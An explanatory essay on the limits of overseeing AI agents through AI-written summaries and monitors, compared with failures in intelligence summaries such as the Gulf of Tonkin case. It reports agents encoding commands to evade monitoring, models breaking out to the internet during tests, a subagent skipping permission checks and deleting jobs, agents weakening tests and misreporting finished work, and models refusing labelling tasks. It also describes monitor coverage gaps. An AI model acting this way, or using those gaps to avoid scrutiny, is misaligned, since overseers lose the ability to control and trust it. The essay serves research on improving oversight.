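# What human overseers lose when they see AI agents only through AI-written summaries

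## What oversight by summary is, and why intelligence agencies are a useful comparison

Oversight by summary means supervising an AI system by reading an account of its activity, usually written by an AI model, instead of the record of the activity itself. For example, a programmer gives a coding model a job and later reads a paragraph about which files changed and whether the tests passed. A safety team that cannot read everything its company's models did overnight works from a list of flagged cases, each with a few lines of explanation.

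*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties of an AI system. This covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after something has gone wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, where Taylor and Heitmann work, is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) lists four things overseers can look at: a model's internal computations, the reasoning text it produces while working, its actions in the outside world, and the messages AI systems send one another. Except for the internal computations, nearly all of this reaches people as text, far more than a reviewer (the person who decides whether an agent's conduct was acceptable) can read.

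### What an agent does and what its transcript contains

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as files, code and websites. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, sends it the task and a list of available tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. The harness executes the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes its next request based on everything so far. This loop repeats until the model has no more requests and writes a closing message to the user. An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent, which runs its own loop and sends back a result.

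The transcript is the full record of such a run, including every message, tool call and tool result, and any reasoning text the harness has kept. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the developer of the Claude models, separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A person with the whole transcript can look for a tool result that confirms the booking, which someone who sees only the closing sentence cannot do.

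Some agent runs are now very long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 received a research brief and had to produce a finished machine-learning paper. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 subagents, and a human operator sent it 57 messages. The run generated about 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, each about three quarters of an English word), and 89% of them came from the subagents' work. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about sixteen working weeks to read it all.

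Everyday coding runs are shorter but still long. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) measured 3,973 attempts by models from 2024 and 2025 at a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, and the average transcript had 35,664 lines and about three million characters. Claude 4's runs averaged 2,004 lines in one harness (the software that drives and records a run) and 144,587 in another, on tasks from the same set, so a good part of the length probably comes from the harness. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) similarly notes that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

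The passages that matter can be very rare. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) counted 355,942 tool calls in 5,851 sessions that real developers recorded with coding agents. Only 1,148, about one in 310, matched a pattern for commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a whole directory. A reviewer who skims will probably miss these commands. A simple text search will find them, but it won't identify poor judgement calls.

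People do poorly with raw logs even when they know what they are looking for. Jyu and colleagues gave five volunteers ten minutes to find items in a set of 25 transcripts, such as a run in which the agent repeated one command at least twenty times. With a plain command-line viewer, nobody finished the tasks and the volunteers got 2 of 25 answers right, compared with 21 of 25 with the graphical tool being tested. The study was too small, and its tasks too suited to visual search, to show how large the gap is in general.

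Agents are gaining more power to change things. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for direct action, such as editing files, running code or making financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. Pilditch and colleagues point out that reviewers' time does not grow with the volume of transcripts. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) complain that developers and regulators tell users to "audit" and "double-check" an agent's work when users have virtually no means to do so.

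Even well-funded professional investigators end up delegating the reading to AI. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read them, and warned in its findings that these "often-unreliable" assistants might have made errors that nobody had caught.

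### Four texts that stand in for the transcript

The summary a reviewer reads in place of the transcript may come from any one of several writers, and it matters a good deal which one wrote it and what that writer was able to see.

The most familiar kind of summary is the self-report, the agent's own account of what it did, usually its final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compare it with the log of tool calls, which the harness, not the agent, records as the calls happen. In a short run, the agent is best placed to report what happened because the whole history is still in its context when it writes. This stops being true when it uses subagents. Anthropic's guide to managing a model's context describes subagents as isolating work in their own context, which means that the lead agent normally receives their results but not the steps behind them. In the 13-million-token research run,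 a self-report from the lead agent would have been based largely on other agents' reports.

A summariser is a model that condenses transcripts written by other agents. It takes no part in the work they record, but reads them afterwards, following instructions from whoever set it up. METR's assistants did this kind of work. Transect, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, also uses models to do it, in a more structured way. It divides a run into phases, labels each phase and links every label to its place in the transcript. A summariser may use only part of the record even when all of it is available. For example, Transect's standard labels for subagents come from the instructions the lead agent gave them, and Pilditch and colleagues caution that a subagent may have done something else.

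A monitor is a model that reads transcripts and flags some of them for people. Its text is an alert: a verdict, an explanation and, in better designs, a pointer to the evidence. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, study monitors for software work that pick out decisions a user would want to know about. In one of their constructed cases, the code that scores a model's answers no longer requires an exact match with the right answer and accepts anything similar in meaning. All the existing tests still pass, but the score now means something different. An alert about that is worth having. What sets this kind of text apart is that the reviewer gets nothing at all about the runs the monitor passed over, and so depends on the monitor's threshold as well as its prose. Hall and Thompson, testing models on transcripts that people had already labelled, found that the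 strongest caught nearly all cheating on tests and around 80% of cases where an agent hid its abilities, if one accepted false alarms on 5% of innocent runs. Catching more meant sifting through more false alarms. (How AI companies arrange monitors and summarisers in working systems is a subject for the next section.)

Unlike the other summaries, the handoff summary is written for the agent itself. A model can take in only so much text at once, and Anthropic notes that its recall gets worse as the text grows, even before it reaches that limit. A common remedy is compaction, in which the harness has a model summarise the history so far and the agent continues from the summary instead of the original. The summary favours what the agent needs for its next step, so there is no obvious reason for it to include details that only an overseer would care about. Reviewers may read handoff summaries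 directly when they open a transcript halfway through, but more often the summaries affect them indirectly. The research run went through eight compactions. Unless the agent had kept notes or reopened old files, by the end it had only a condensed version of its early work, and any self-report it then wrote was partly based on earlier summaries.

### How intelligence reaches an official

Intelligence agencies have organised themselves around the same shortage of reading time for decades. They collect raw reporting, which is material that analysts have not yet interpreted, such as intercepted messages and informants' reports. Analysts compare these items, judge what they mean together and write a finished product for officials, known as consumers. These consumers may be generals, ministers or presidents, and they rarely see the raw reporting.

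Two American intelligence products come up repeatedly in discussions of how this goes wrong. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US agencies' joint formal assessment of a question, such as whether a country is building nuclear weapons. It can run to many dozens of pages, and it opens with a short summary, the Key Judgments, which may be all that an official reads. The President's Daily Brief (PDB) is a short daily set of articles written for the president. The Key Judgments therefore condense reporting that the NIE has already condensed, while the PDB condenses the reporting in one step.

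The best-known failure is the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, in which the agencies assessed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, possessed biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tons of chemical ones. Investigators found after the invasion that these assessments were wrong, and President George W. Bush appointed a commission to explain the error. The WMD Commission's *Case Study: Iraq* (2005) puts part of the blame on poor collection and analysis, and part on the agencies' failure to tell policymakers how thin the evidence was. Nearly everything the agencies had on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commissioners also criticised the format of the President's Daily Brief, because its short articles left little room to express doubt and their headlines left out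 doubt altogether. They added that a run of daily items on one topic feels like confirmation even when every item comes from the same source.

Congress responded with a 2004 law that, among other things, required proper standards for written analysis. McMahon (2024) recounts in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that this led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose nine analytic tradecraft standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty and distinguish evidence from their own assumptions.

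### The comparison

In both settings, a decision-maker relies on a summary, cannot easily check it, and influences the people or models that write it. The comparison is limited to these features of how information reaches the decision-maker. It does not depend on models being like analysts, and the two differ in several respects, which are covered in the later section on writing standards.

A reviewer can usually open an AI agent's transcript but finds it too long to check, while an intelligence official also faces secrecy and lacks the specialist knowledge needed to make sense of an intercept. Both end up depending on the summaries they receive. Before his speech to the United Nations in early 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell tried to remove questionable material, but he could work only with what the agencies passed up to him. By then people inside the agencies had serious doubts about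 the source known as Curveball, and according to the WMD Commission those doubts never reached Powell.

Officials influence analysts by choosing the questions they answer and by reacting to the answers. Reviewers and their employers have more direct influence over the AI writer. They pick the model, write its instructions and often define the categories into which it must sort an agent's behaviour. Developers also train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Pilditch and colleagues worry that a series of such choices, though individually defensible, can lead to findings nobody can reproduce. None of this requires anyone to pressure the writer. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure behind the Iraq assessments, although it relied largely on analysts' accounts of their own conduct.

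Intelligence agencies are a useful comparison because outsiders have been able to examine both the source material and the final summaries. The commissioners had access to everything from raw operational traffic to the articles written for the president, so they could see what had been dropped or changed in between. Researchers have only begun to make such comparisons for AI agents.

Four problems recur in both intelligence summaries and AI-written ones. The most basic is omission, because the reader cannot tell from a summary what the writer left out. The second is unchecked claims, which the writer repeats from an informant, a subagent or a tool without testing them, and which look the same on the page as tested ones. The third is framing, where the choice of words changes the reader's impression of what happened. In McMahon's example, a surveillance subject ran stop lights, went the wrong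 way down a one-way street and pulled over, all of which a summary might reduce to driving "evasively". The fourth is pressure from the reader, which analysts call politicization when it bends intelligence towards a consumer's preferences or in support of a policy. It can affect any writer, human or model, that has learned which answers readers like.

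## How monitoring systems turn agent activity into summaries

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The company expected spam and fraud, as well as abuses nobody had thought of yet. In February 2025 Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described how Anthropic watched for both in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. Their system looks for misuse by Claude's users, but the method would work much the same way for misbehaviour by Claude itself.

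### Why Anthropic chose summaries

Companies usually monitor models with classifiers, which score each exchange for a known kind of harm. This scoring misses click farms, which click on adverts over and over to defraud the advertisers. A single request for Claude to click a button looks the same whether it comes from a click farm or from someone testing a website, so it gets the same harmless score, and hundreds of harmless scores add up to a harmless total. Short written descriptions keep the details that reveal the pattern. If three hundred descriptions of one user's requests all have Claude opening a page, clicking an advert and leaving, anyone who reads them together can recognise the fraud.

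Classifiers also tend to find only the harms they were built to find. Sumers and colleagues gave their summariser a list of harms but told it to flag anything else that was plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not cover. Having staff search unflagged traffic for unlisted harms would have been impractical at that scale and raised privacy concerns.

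This is a good argument for summaries, and it would hold even if reviewers had unlimited time. Some harms exist only in a pattern across transcripts, so a person who read each transcript separately could miss them.

### From one interaction to a report on a user

The summariser takes in a single interaction, meaning all of the model's inputs and outputs, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It reduces this to a few hundred tokens in a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact instructions secret to make it harder to attack.

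A model then reads up to several hundred of these interaction summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. This summary breaks the user's activity down by type, discusses possible harms and cites representative interactions. If it covers 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, it condenses 30 million tokens into one report. The model works only from the short interaction summaries, so it cannot recover details that the first step left out.

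The instructions also define tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns the activity to a tier. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide which reports people should see. A reviewer reads the usage summary first and, if it seems to describe a violation, opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user. Apart from the activity of known testers, the worst behaviour it had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

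The citations and the random sample protect users against false accusations, but they help little when a usage summary wrongly makes someone look harmless, because the reviewer then has no reason to open anything.

### What the quality test measured

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which uses the system, compared interaction summaries with the originals. They judged whether each summary was accurate (contained nothing invented) and complete (captured everything important), answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". They answered "Mostly" or better for 96% of the summaries on accuracy and 98% on completeness. These are the shares of summaries good enough for judging harm. The share without any fault may be lower, because "Mostly" allowed for minor faults.

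The summariser was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the results are impressive for a model from 2024. But they don't show how often the summary of a seriously harmful interaction leaves out the harm, which is what an overseer would most like to know. The raters scored a varied sample that mixed real use with deliberate attempts at misuse by Anthropic's own testers, and Sumers and colleagues published a single average for each question. Where harmful interactions are rare, a summariser could miss most of them and still score 98%.

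The team ran no comparable test on usage summaries, which contain broader inferences that are harder to mark right or wrong. It called them "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" but gave no number. The team did calculate precision (the share of flagged users who had really broken the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breakers the system flagged). But it used the reviewers' decisions as the right answers, and the reviewers had started from the usage summary. If a summary left out a violation and the reviewer moved on, the miss would probably have been counted as a correct all-clear, so the measured recall is likely too high.

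### Clio and trends across many users

Anthropic's other summarising system, Clio, shows what people in general use Claude for. It groups similar conversations into clusters. A model then reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary without private details (*Clio*, 2024). Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so a reader can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to requests for help writing a dark comedy.

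Privacy concerns influence the whole design of these monitoring systems. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from them, lists the safeguards. One model records the main features of each conversation and removes personal details. Another writes a two-sentence summary of each cluster of conversations, and a third grades that summary from 1 to 5 for privacy protection.

Clio is well suited to tracking whether a kind of use is becoming more common. It is nearly useless for judging whether a particular conversation was dangerous, because the details it removes to protect users are often the ones an investigator would need. Hierarchical summarization keeps more of these details and instead protects users by restricting access to the summaries. According to Sumers and colleagues, only the Safeguards team uses it, and its summaries fall under the same access rules as the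 original conversations.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own agents

OpenAI's internal monitor checks the company's own coding agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the company or the user intended. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor, a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, received the full transcript, including the agent's reasoning, and sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. The cases it caught included agents that encoded their commands to get around monitoring and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet.

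Unlike hierarchical summarization, this approach has the monitor judge the transcript itself, so it cannot lose a detail because an earlier summary left it out. But a monitor that takes one transcript at a time still has trouble detecting click farms, and would struggle to spot a plan spread thinly over many runs.

A model reads the 99.9%, and people read very little of it. The figure also depends on which traffic the company counts. In July and August 2026, Rein and Kaufman examined from inside the company how much agent activity the system covered and whether agents could disable it (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports the resulting estimates. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 99.2% of internal traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents that reached the stronger models through the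 Responses API, an interface for other software, the figure was between 75% and 94%, with a good deal of uncertainty either way. Coverage seems to be weakest for unusual setups, which may also be where unusual behaviour is most likely.

The system has since grown. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in late October, lists four automated layers that come before any human response. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal computations. Above them are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and a further stage of automated investigation. The person at the end probably receives something closer to a case file than a one-line alert. A case file is more useful, but it gives that person many more AI-written claims to check.

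### Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents

Anthropic monitors its internal agents mostly offline, after they have acted. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the monitoring rates the company disclosed that month. One monitor reads all the output that models produce with extended reasoning in the common agent harnesses, but not the prompts. A second monitor also reads the prompts, but covers 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding harnesses, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest.

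When an agent writes that the tests have passed, a monitor that receives only the model's output has nothing to compare the statement with, because the test results come back to the agent as part of its next prompt. The second monitor could make the comparison, but only for the traffic it samples. A later stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for researchers to read. The blogger adds that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's decision to raise one of its risk ratings all occurred in traffic with the 0.2% rate.

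Evaluations, in which a company tests what a model can do, were monitored less thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of the transcripts. When it later searched the full set of about 481 million transcripts, it found four cases in which models taking cybersecurity tests had gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that one case dated from January but came to light only in August, so the evidence was in a transcript for about seven months before anyone found it. A model can evidently read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so the delay came from decisions about which ones to review.

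Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal agent use. It has also added a classifier that monitors test environments in real time. If a model tries to break out, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

People can also filter out real problems. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags on flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer.

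### Asking questions of a whole set of transcripts

All the systems described so far have preset criteria for what is worth a person's attention, but Docent, a tool that the research organisation Transluce introduced in *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, lets the reviewer choose what to look for. A developer might ask Docent why an agent keeps failing a certain test. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the tool then investigates the whole collection of runs and writes a report that cites every run behind each claim.

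Docent does this with two kinds of step, which deserve different amounts of trust. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes query steps, which filter, group or count the stored data and give the same answer every time, and reading steps, in which a language model evaluates what a query returns. For example, a query might count 40 runs that scored zero, and anyone could repeat that count. If a reading step then finds cheating in 30 of them, that finding is a model's opinion and covers only the runs the query selected. Transluce tries to make such opinions more consistent by helping users turn a vague idea like "cheating" into a detailed procedure for the model to follow, and by letting people label runs themselves.

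*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how METR used AI assistants after the Hugging Face incident to look for patterns and pick out a few passages for people to read. The assistants, many with large trees of subagents, produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The analysis was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings, so the investigators took a good deal on trust. One assistant missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

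The model that read the transcripts had also taken part in the hack. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this. But the investigators had six days to go through the transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another, and Wijk and colleagues think a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI. A large part of their aim was to understand how the agents worked together, which is hard to see from any one transcript.

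How much these errors matter depends on what the auditor is for. Hall and Thompson conclude from their tests that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common a kind of misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough for catching nearly every case. An estimate can still be useful with a few mistakes in either direction. Two of the newest models they tried, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, also refused to label the transcripts at all. A different prompt would probably have fixed this, but anyone who swaps a newer model into a monitoring system should check that it still works.

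### What a reviewer can open, and what is already gone

| System | What a person can open | What drops out before anyone looks |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical summarization (Anthropic, 2025) | Usage summaries, the interactions they cite and a random sample of others | Users whose activity falls in a low harm tier |
| Clio (Anthropic, 2024) | Titles and short summaries of clusters, arranged in a hierarchy | Personal details, and anything too unusual to show up in a cluster's summary |
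| OpenAI's internal monitor (March 2026) | The cases that the monitor rates as more serious | Everything the monitor rates as minor or harmless, and the small share of traffic outside its coverage |
| Anthropic's offline monitoring (August 2026) | About 50 transcripts a week | Traffic outside the samples, and flags that the second stage treats as false alarms |
| Docent (Transluce) | The runs that a report cites, and the rest of the collection | Nothing for good, although the model reads only what a query returns |

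Docent's users can open everything because they already have the transcripts. For the AI companies' own systems, the table lists what each system shows reviewers. Those reviewers could in principle open far more, subject to privacy rules.

### Activity that never reaches a monitor

The table leaves out activity that nobody recorded or passed on for review. Anthropic hires contractors through other firms to chat with its models and give feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, their conversations ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flags, so nothing from about 133 million exchanges reached a reviewer. Anyone reading the flags in those months would have seen no sign of trouble from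 the contractors. But Anthropic had kept transcripts, and when it later ran a model over them, it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

In another case, Anthropic was not logging an employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of it only because the jobs had disappeared. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

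## Facts left out of the summary

An organisation can keep a complete record of events and still give its decision-makers a false picture if the summary they read leaves facts out. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did this in August 1964 after a naval incident off North Vietnam. The case is unusually well documented because historians can now compare the NSA's summaries with the intercepts they were based on.

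### The Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964

On 2 August 1964 three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack. The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds at radar contacts, although pilots overhead saw no boats. Within hours President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam, and on 7 August Congress passed a resolution that he later used as authority to escalate the war. In *Tonkin Gulf and the Escalation of the Vietnam War*, the historian Edwin Moïse (2019) concludes from American records, interviews and the interrogation of captured North Vietnamese sailors that there was no second attack and that the original report was an honest mistake. A few former naval officers still insist that the attack was real.

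Robert Hanyok, a historian at NSA, reexamined the intercepts in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. According to Moïse's *Vietnam War Bibliography*, the study first appeared as a top-secret article in an NSA journal in 2001, and the agency released it in November 2005. Hanyok identified 122 relevant intelligence products (reports and translations based on intercepts), of which the official version of events used 15. NSA had kept nearly 90% of the material out of its summary reports, including the part showing that, on that night, the North Vietnamese navy was salvaging two torpedo boats damaged on 2 August.

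On the evening of 4 August, Marines at a listening post in Phu Bai, South Vietnam, warned that three boats had been ordered to prepare for military operations, possibly against the destroyers. The intercepted message named no target, and the Marines had only the first part of it. A Navy station in the Philippines read the same message as an order to refuel a damaged boat, but gave its report a lower priority, so it came out about two hours after the shooting had stopped. Almost at the moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai undercut its own warning by reporting that one of the three boats was about to be towed and would probably take no part in any operation.

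In its first summary, NSA noted that later messages suggested none of the three boats had taken part, but it did not identify those messages. It then proposed that boats from another base had carried out the attack. Hanyok calculated that those boats would have needed to travel at nearly seventy miles an hour, 58% above their top speed.

Some summaries presented real fragments of evidence without their context. On 6 August NSA offered a message that "Khoai had met the enemy" as confirmation of the attack. Hanyok traced it to an order about a possible future clash, sent after the supposed battle. The order told a patrol boat that when it met the enemy, one of the torpedo boats must mobilise. Another summary reported that two aircraft, presumably North Vietnamese, had apparently shadowed the destroyers. The original report described two single-propeller planes, probably American, approaching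 a North Vietnamese merchant ship. The summaries cited no source reports, although NSA's rules for such summaries required it, and Hanyok needed extensive research to find the originals.

The summaries never mentioned that on 4 August the listeners picked up no messages directing an attack. During the real attack on 2 August, they had picked up orders to the boats and reports of the destroyer's position. NSA urgently asked the interception team aboard the Maddox for proof, and the team replied that it had none. This omission was especially hard to notice because the summaries listed the intercepts that seemed to fit, and such a list does not show what the listeners looked for and did not find.

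The most influential document was a translation that NSA issued while officials in Washington were still trying to confirm the attack. It apparently joined two separate messages into one and changed "we sacrificed two comrades", the wording in the Navy station's version, to "we sacrificed two ships". The original phrase probably referred to casualties from 2 August. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs listed five pieces of evidence for the attack, two came from this translation.

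In October 1964 NSA completed a chronology of the incident. Hanyok counted 59 intelligence products that were relevant to the events of 4 August, and the chronology included six, described as "representative samples". All six seemed to show hostile intent. The other 53 covered the salvage work, the warnings to North Vietnamese boats to avoid the Americans, and evidence that North Vietnam had lost track of the destroyers. When Senate committees investigated in 1968 and 1975, NSA gave them material from this chronology, so the original selection still limited what investigators could see in 1975.

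### What survives the dispute

Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy and records, responded in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no attack but denied that NSA had kept the full picture from the government. He said the agency sent its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other customers. One manager from the time recalled that officials wanted all the intercepts so they could do their own analysis. Even the doubt over "comrades" and "ships" reached Johnson. Giles described the October chronology as an internal history with very limited distribution. He added that the retaliation rested mainly on eyewitness reports from the destroyers, and that the lack of an intercepted attack order could not prove there was no attack.

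Hanyok answered seven of these points in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). He cited an August 1964 memorandum showing that the chronology began as a joint post-mortem for the directors of NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Johnson did hear about the two translations, but experts told him that "comrades" could mean boats, which is wrong in Vietnamese. Nobody seems to have checked the original text to settle the matter, and that text is now missing. Giles thought NSA might have destroyed it routinely for lack of space. Hanyok found a 1967 memorandum that placed the original intercepts in an NSA store in Maryland. He also showed that McNamara and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, had wanted firmer evidence before launching the strikes. When NSA's translation arrived, Sharp said it "pins it down better than anything so far".

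Both men agree that no attack took place, and Giles does not contest the count of six products out of 59. He maintains that NSA treated the intercepts as inconclusive from 5 August onwards, but that is hard to reconcile with a summary of 6 August that said they demonstrated "irrefutably" that the boats had fought the destroyers. His best point is that the individual reports went out to many customers, which Hanyok's reply does not directly address. If Giles is right, an official could in principle have collected dozens of reports and found the contradictions. That would have been a lot to ask on an afternoon when the president was deciding whether to bomb North Vietnam. People who review AI agents are in much the same position when they have access to a transcript but no time to read it.

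It is also uncertain whether anyone skewed the summaries on purpose. Hanyok considers it likely, but he found no order to do so and no sign of outside pressure. He thinks the NSA staff believed in the attack and explained away whatever did not fit. A writer who sincerely believes the conclusion can leave out as much as a dishonest one, so readers can't rely on a summary just because its writer is honest.

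### When good and bad runs produce the same summary

An agent may skip a required check and then report the job finished in the same words it would have used if it had made the check. Even a careful, intelligent reader cannot tell from the report alone whether the agent skipped it.

Usually the two kinds of run produce somewhat different summaries, and a simple inequality gives the most that this difference can help. Let P(s) be the probability that a bad run produces a particular summary s, and Q(s) the probability that a clean run does. Let D be the detection rate, the share of bad runs that the reader flags, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of clean runs that the reader flags. Then:

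D − F ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

The quantity on the right, called the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences over all possible summaries. It is 0 when bad and clean runs produce each summary equally often, and 1 when they have no summary in common.

The inequality holds because flagging a summary s raises the detection rate by P(s) and the false-alarm rate by Q(s). The gap between the two rates is therefore widest for a reader who flags exactly those summaries that are more common after bad runs than after good ones. That gap is the sum of P(s) − Q(s) over the flagged summaries. Because P and Q each add up to 1, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all summaries.

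Suppose a coding agent sometimes weakens a test so that its code will pass, and that it produces only three kinds of report:

| Report | After a bad run | After a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | 80% | 90% |
| "All tests pass after I updated one" | 15% | 9% |
| "Some tests still fail" | 5% | 1% |

The differences are 10, 6 and 4 percentage points. Half their sum, 10 points, is the largest possible gap between the share of bad runs a reader catches and the share of clean runs the reader wrongly flags. A reader who flags the second and third reports achieves this gap, catching 20% of bad runs and wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. To catch more bad runs, the reader must also flag some of the "all tests pass" reports. Catching 95% of bad runs would mean flagging about 94% of clean ones.

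The limit applies only to a reader who has nothing but the summary, not to someone who reruns the tests or opens the transcript. Reading many summaries together also helps if the misconduct is frequent. Suppose the reader collects 20 reports from each agent, with the same probabilities as in the table, and flags any agent with at least three reports of the second or third kind. This rule would catch 79% of agents that cheated on every run and wrongly flag 32% of agents that never did. But if the distance for a single summary is zero, it stays zero for any number of summaries. Another layer of summarising can't increase the distance either, because a model given only the existing summaries has no further evidence about what happened.

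### An experiment with matched runs

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested what an AI judge misses when it sees only the outcome of a run. A scripted agent handled refund requests at a simulated customer-service desk. Mohammadi took correct runs and added one fault to each, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. The final set had 400 labelled runs, 100 clean and 300 faulty. Four of the six types of fault, accounting for 200 runs, left the agent's final reply unchanged.

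A judge built on a small model from 2024, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, received only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four types of fault, and it flagged the clean versions of the same runs equally often. The difference between the two rates, which Mohammadi calls paired discrimination, was necessarily zero because the judge's input was the same in both cases. Without the clean runs for comparison, the judge would have seemed fairly good at detecting some of the faults.

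The apparent detection rate varied because the judge tended to flag certain kinds of reply even when they had no fault. It flagged 13 of 17 faultless full-price refunds, so any fault placed in such a case looked easy to detect. When Mohammadi reran the judge on the same replies with newer software, its detection rate on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%.

The same model did far better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. When it saw every step but was asked only to judge the reply, its paired discrimination was 0.69 instead of 1.00, and it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy.

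Checking each step did not make the judge check the reply. In another 50 runs the final reply contained an invented promise or claim, and the judge caught nine. Eight of those nine used the same sentence about a voucher. In one run the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record, and the judge went through all six steps and approved the run. (Agents that hide gaps in their own work are a subject for the next section.)

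The perfect score on the four types is unlikely to carry over to real work, where faults are messier. Mohammadi also had a real model handle 60 requests, and 13 of the runs failed automatic checks. The judge that checked each step flagged six of these. In the seven it missed, the agent had stopped early and written as if the request were settled. The score of zero applies to any judge, human or model, that sees only the request and an unchanged reply. A company that reports how much misbehaviour its monitor catches should therefore also report how often the monitor flags matched runs without the misbehaviour.

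### Small losses and rare incidents

Omissions accumulate when one summary is based on another. An important fact may have to pass through a subagent's report, the lead agent's final message and a summariser's account before it reaches a reviewer. If each step kept 90% of such facts, about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would survive all three.

Long runs have more layers of summary. At the same rate, a fact from the beginning of the research run with eight compactions would have a 43% chance of surviving to the end. Such losses tend to be permanent because each handoff summary is the input for the next one, as *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out.

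If three layers of summary each keep 90% of the facts, and each layer's omissions are independent of the others', about 73% of the facts survive. Models with similar training probably drop similar facts, which raises the share that survives, up to 90% if every layer drops exactly the same ones. But the missing facts are then always of the same sort. If an overseer needs that sort of fact, adding a second summariser that also drops it will not help.

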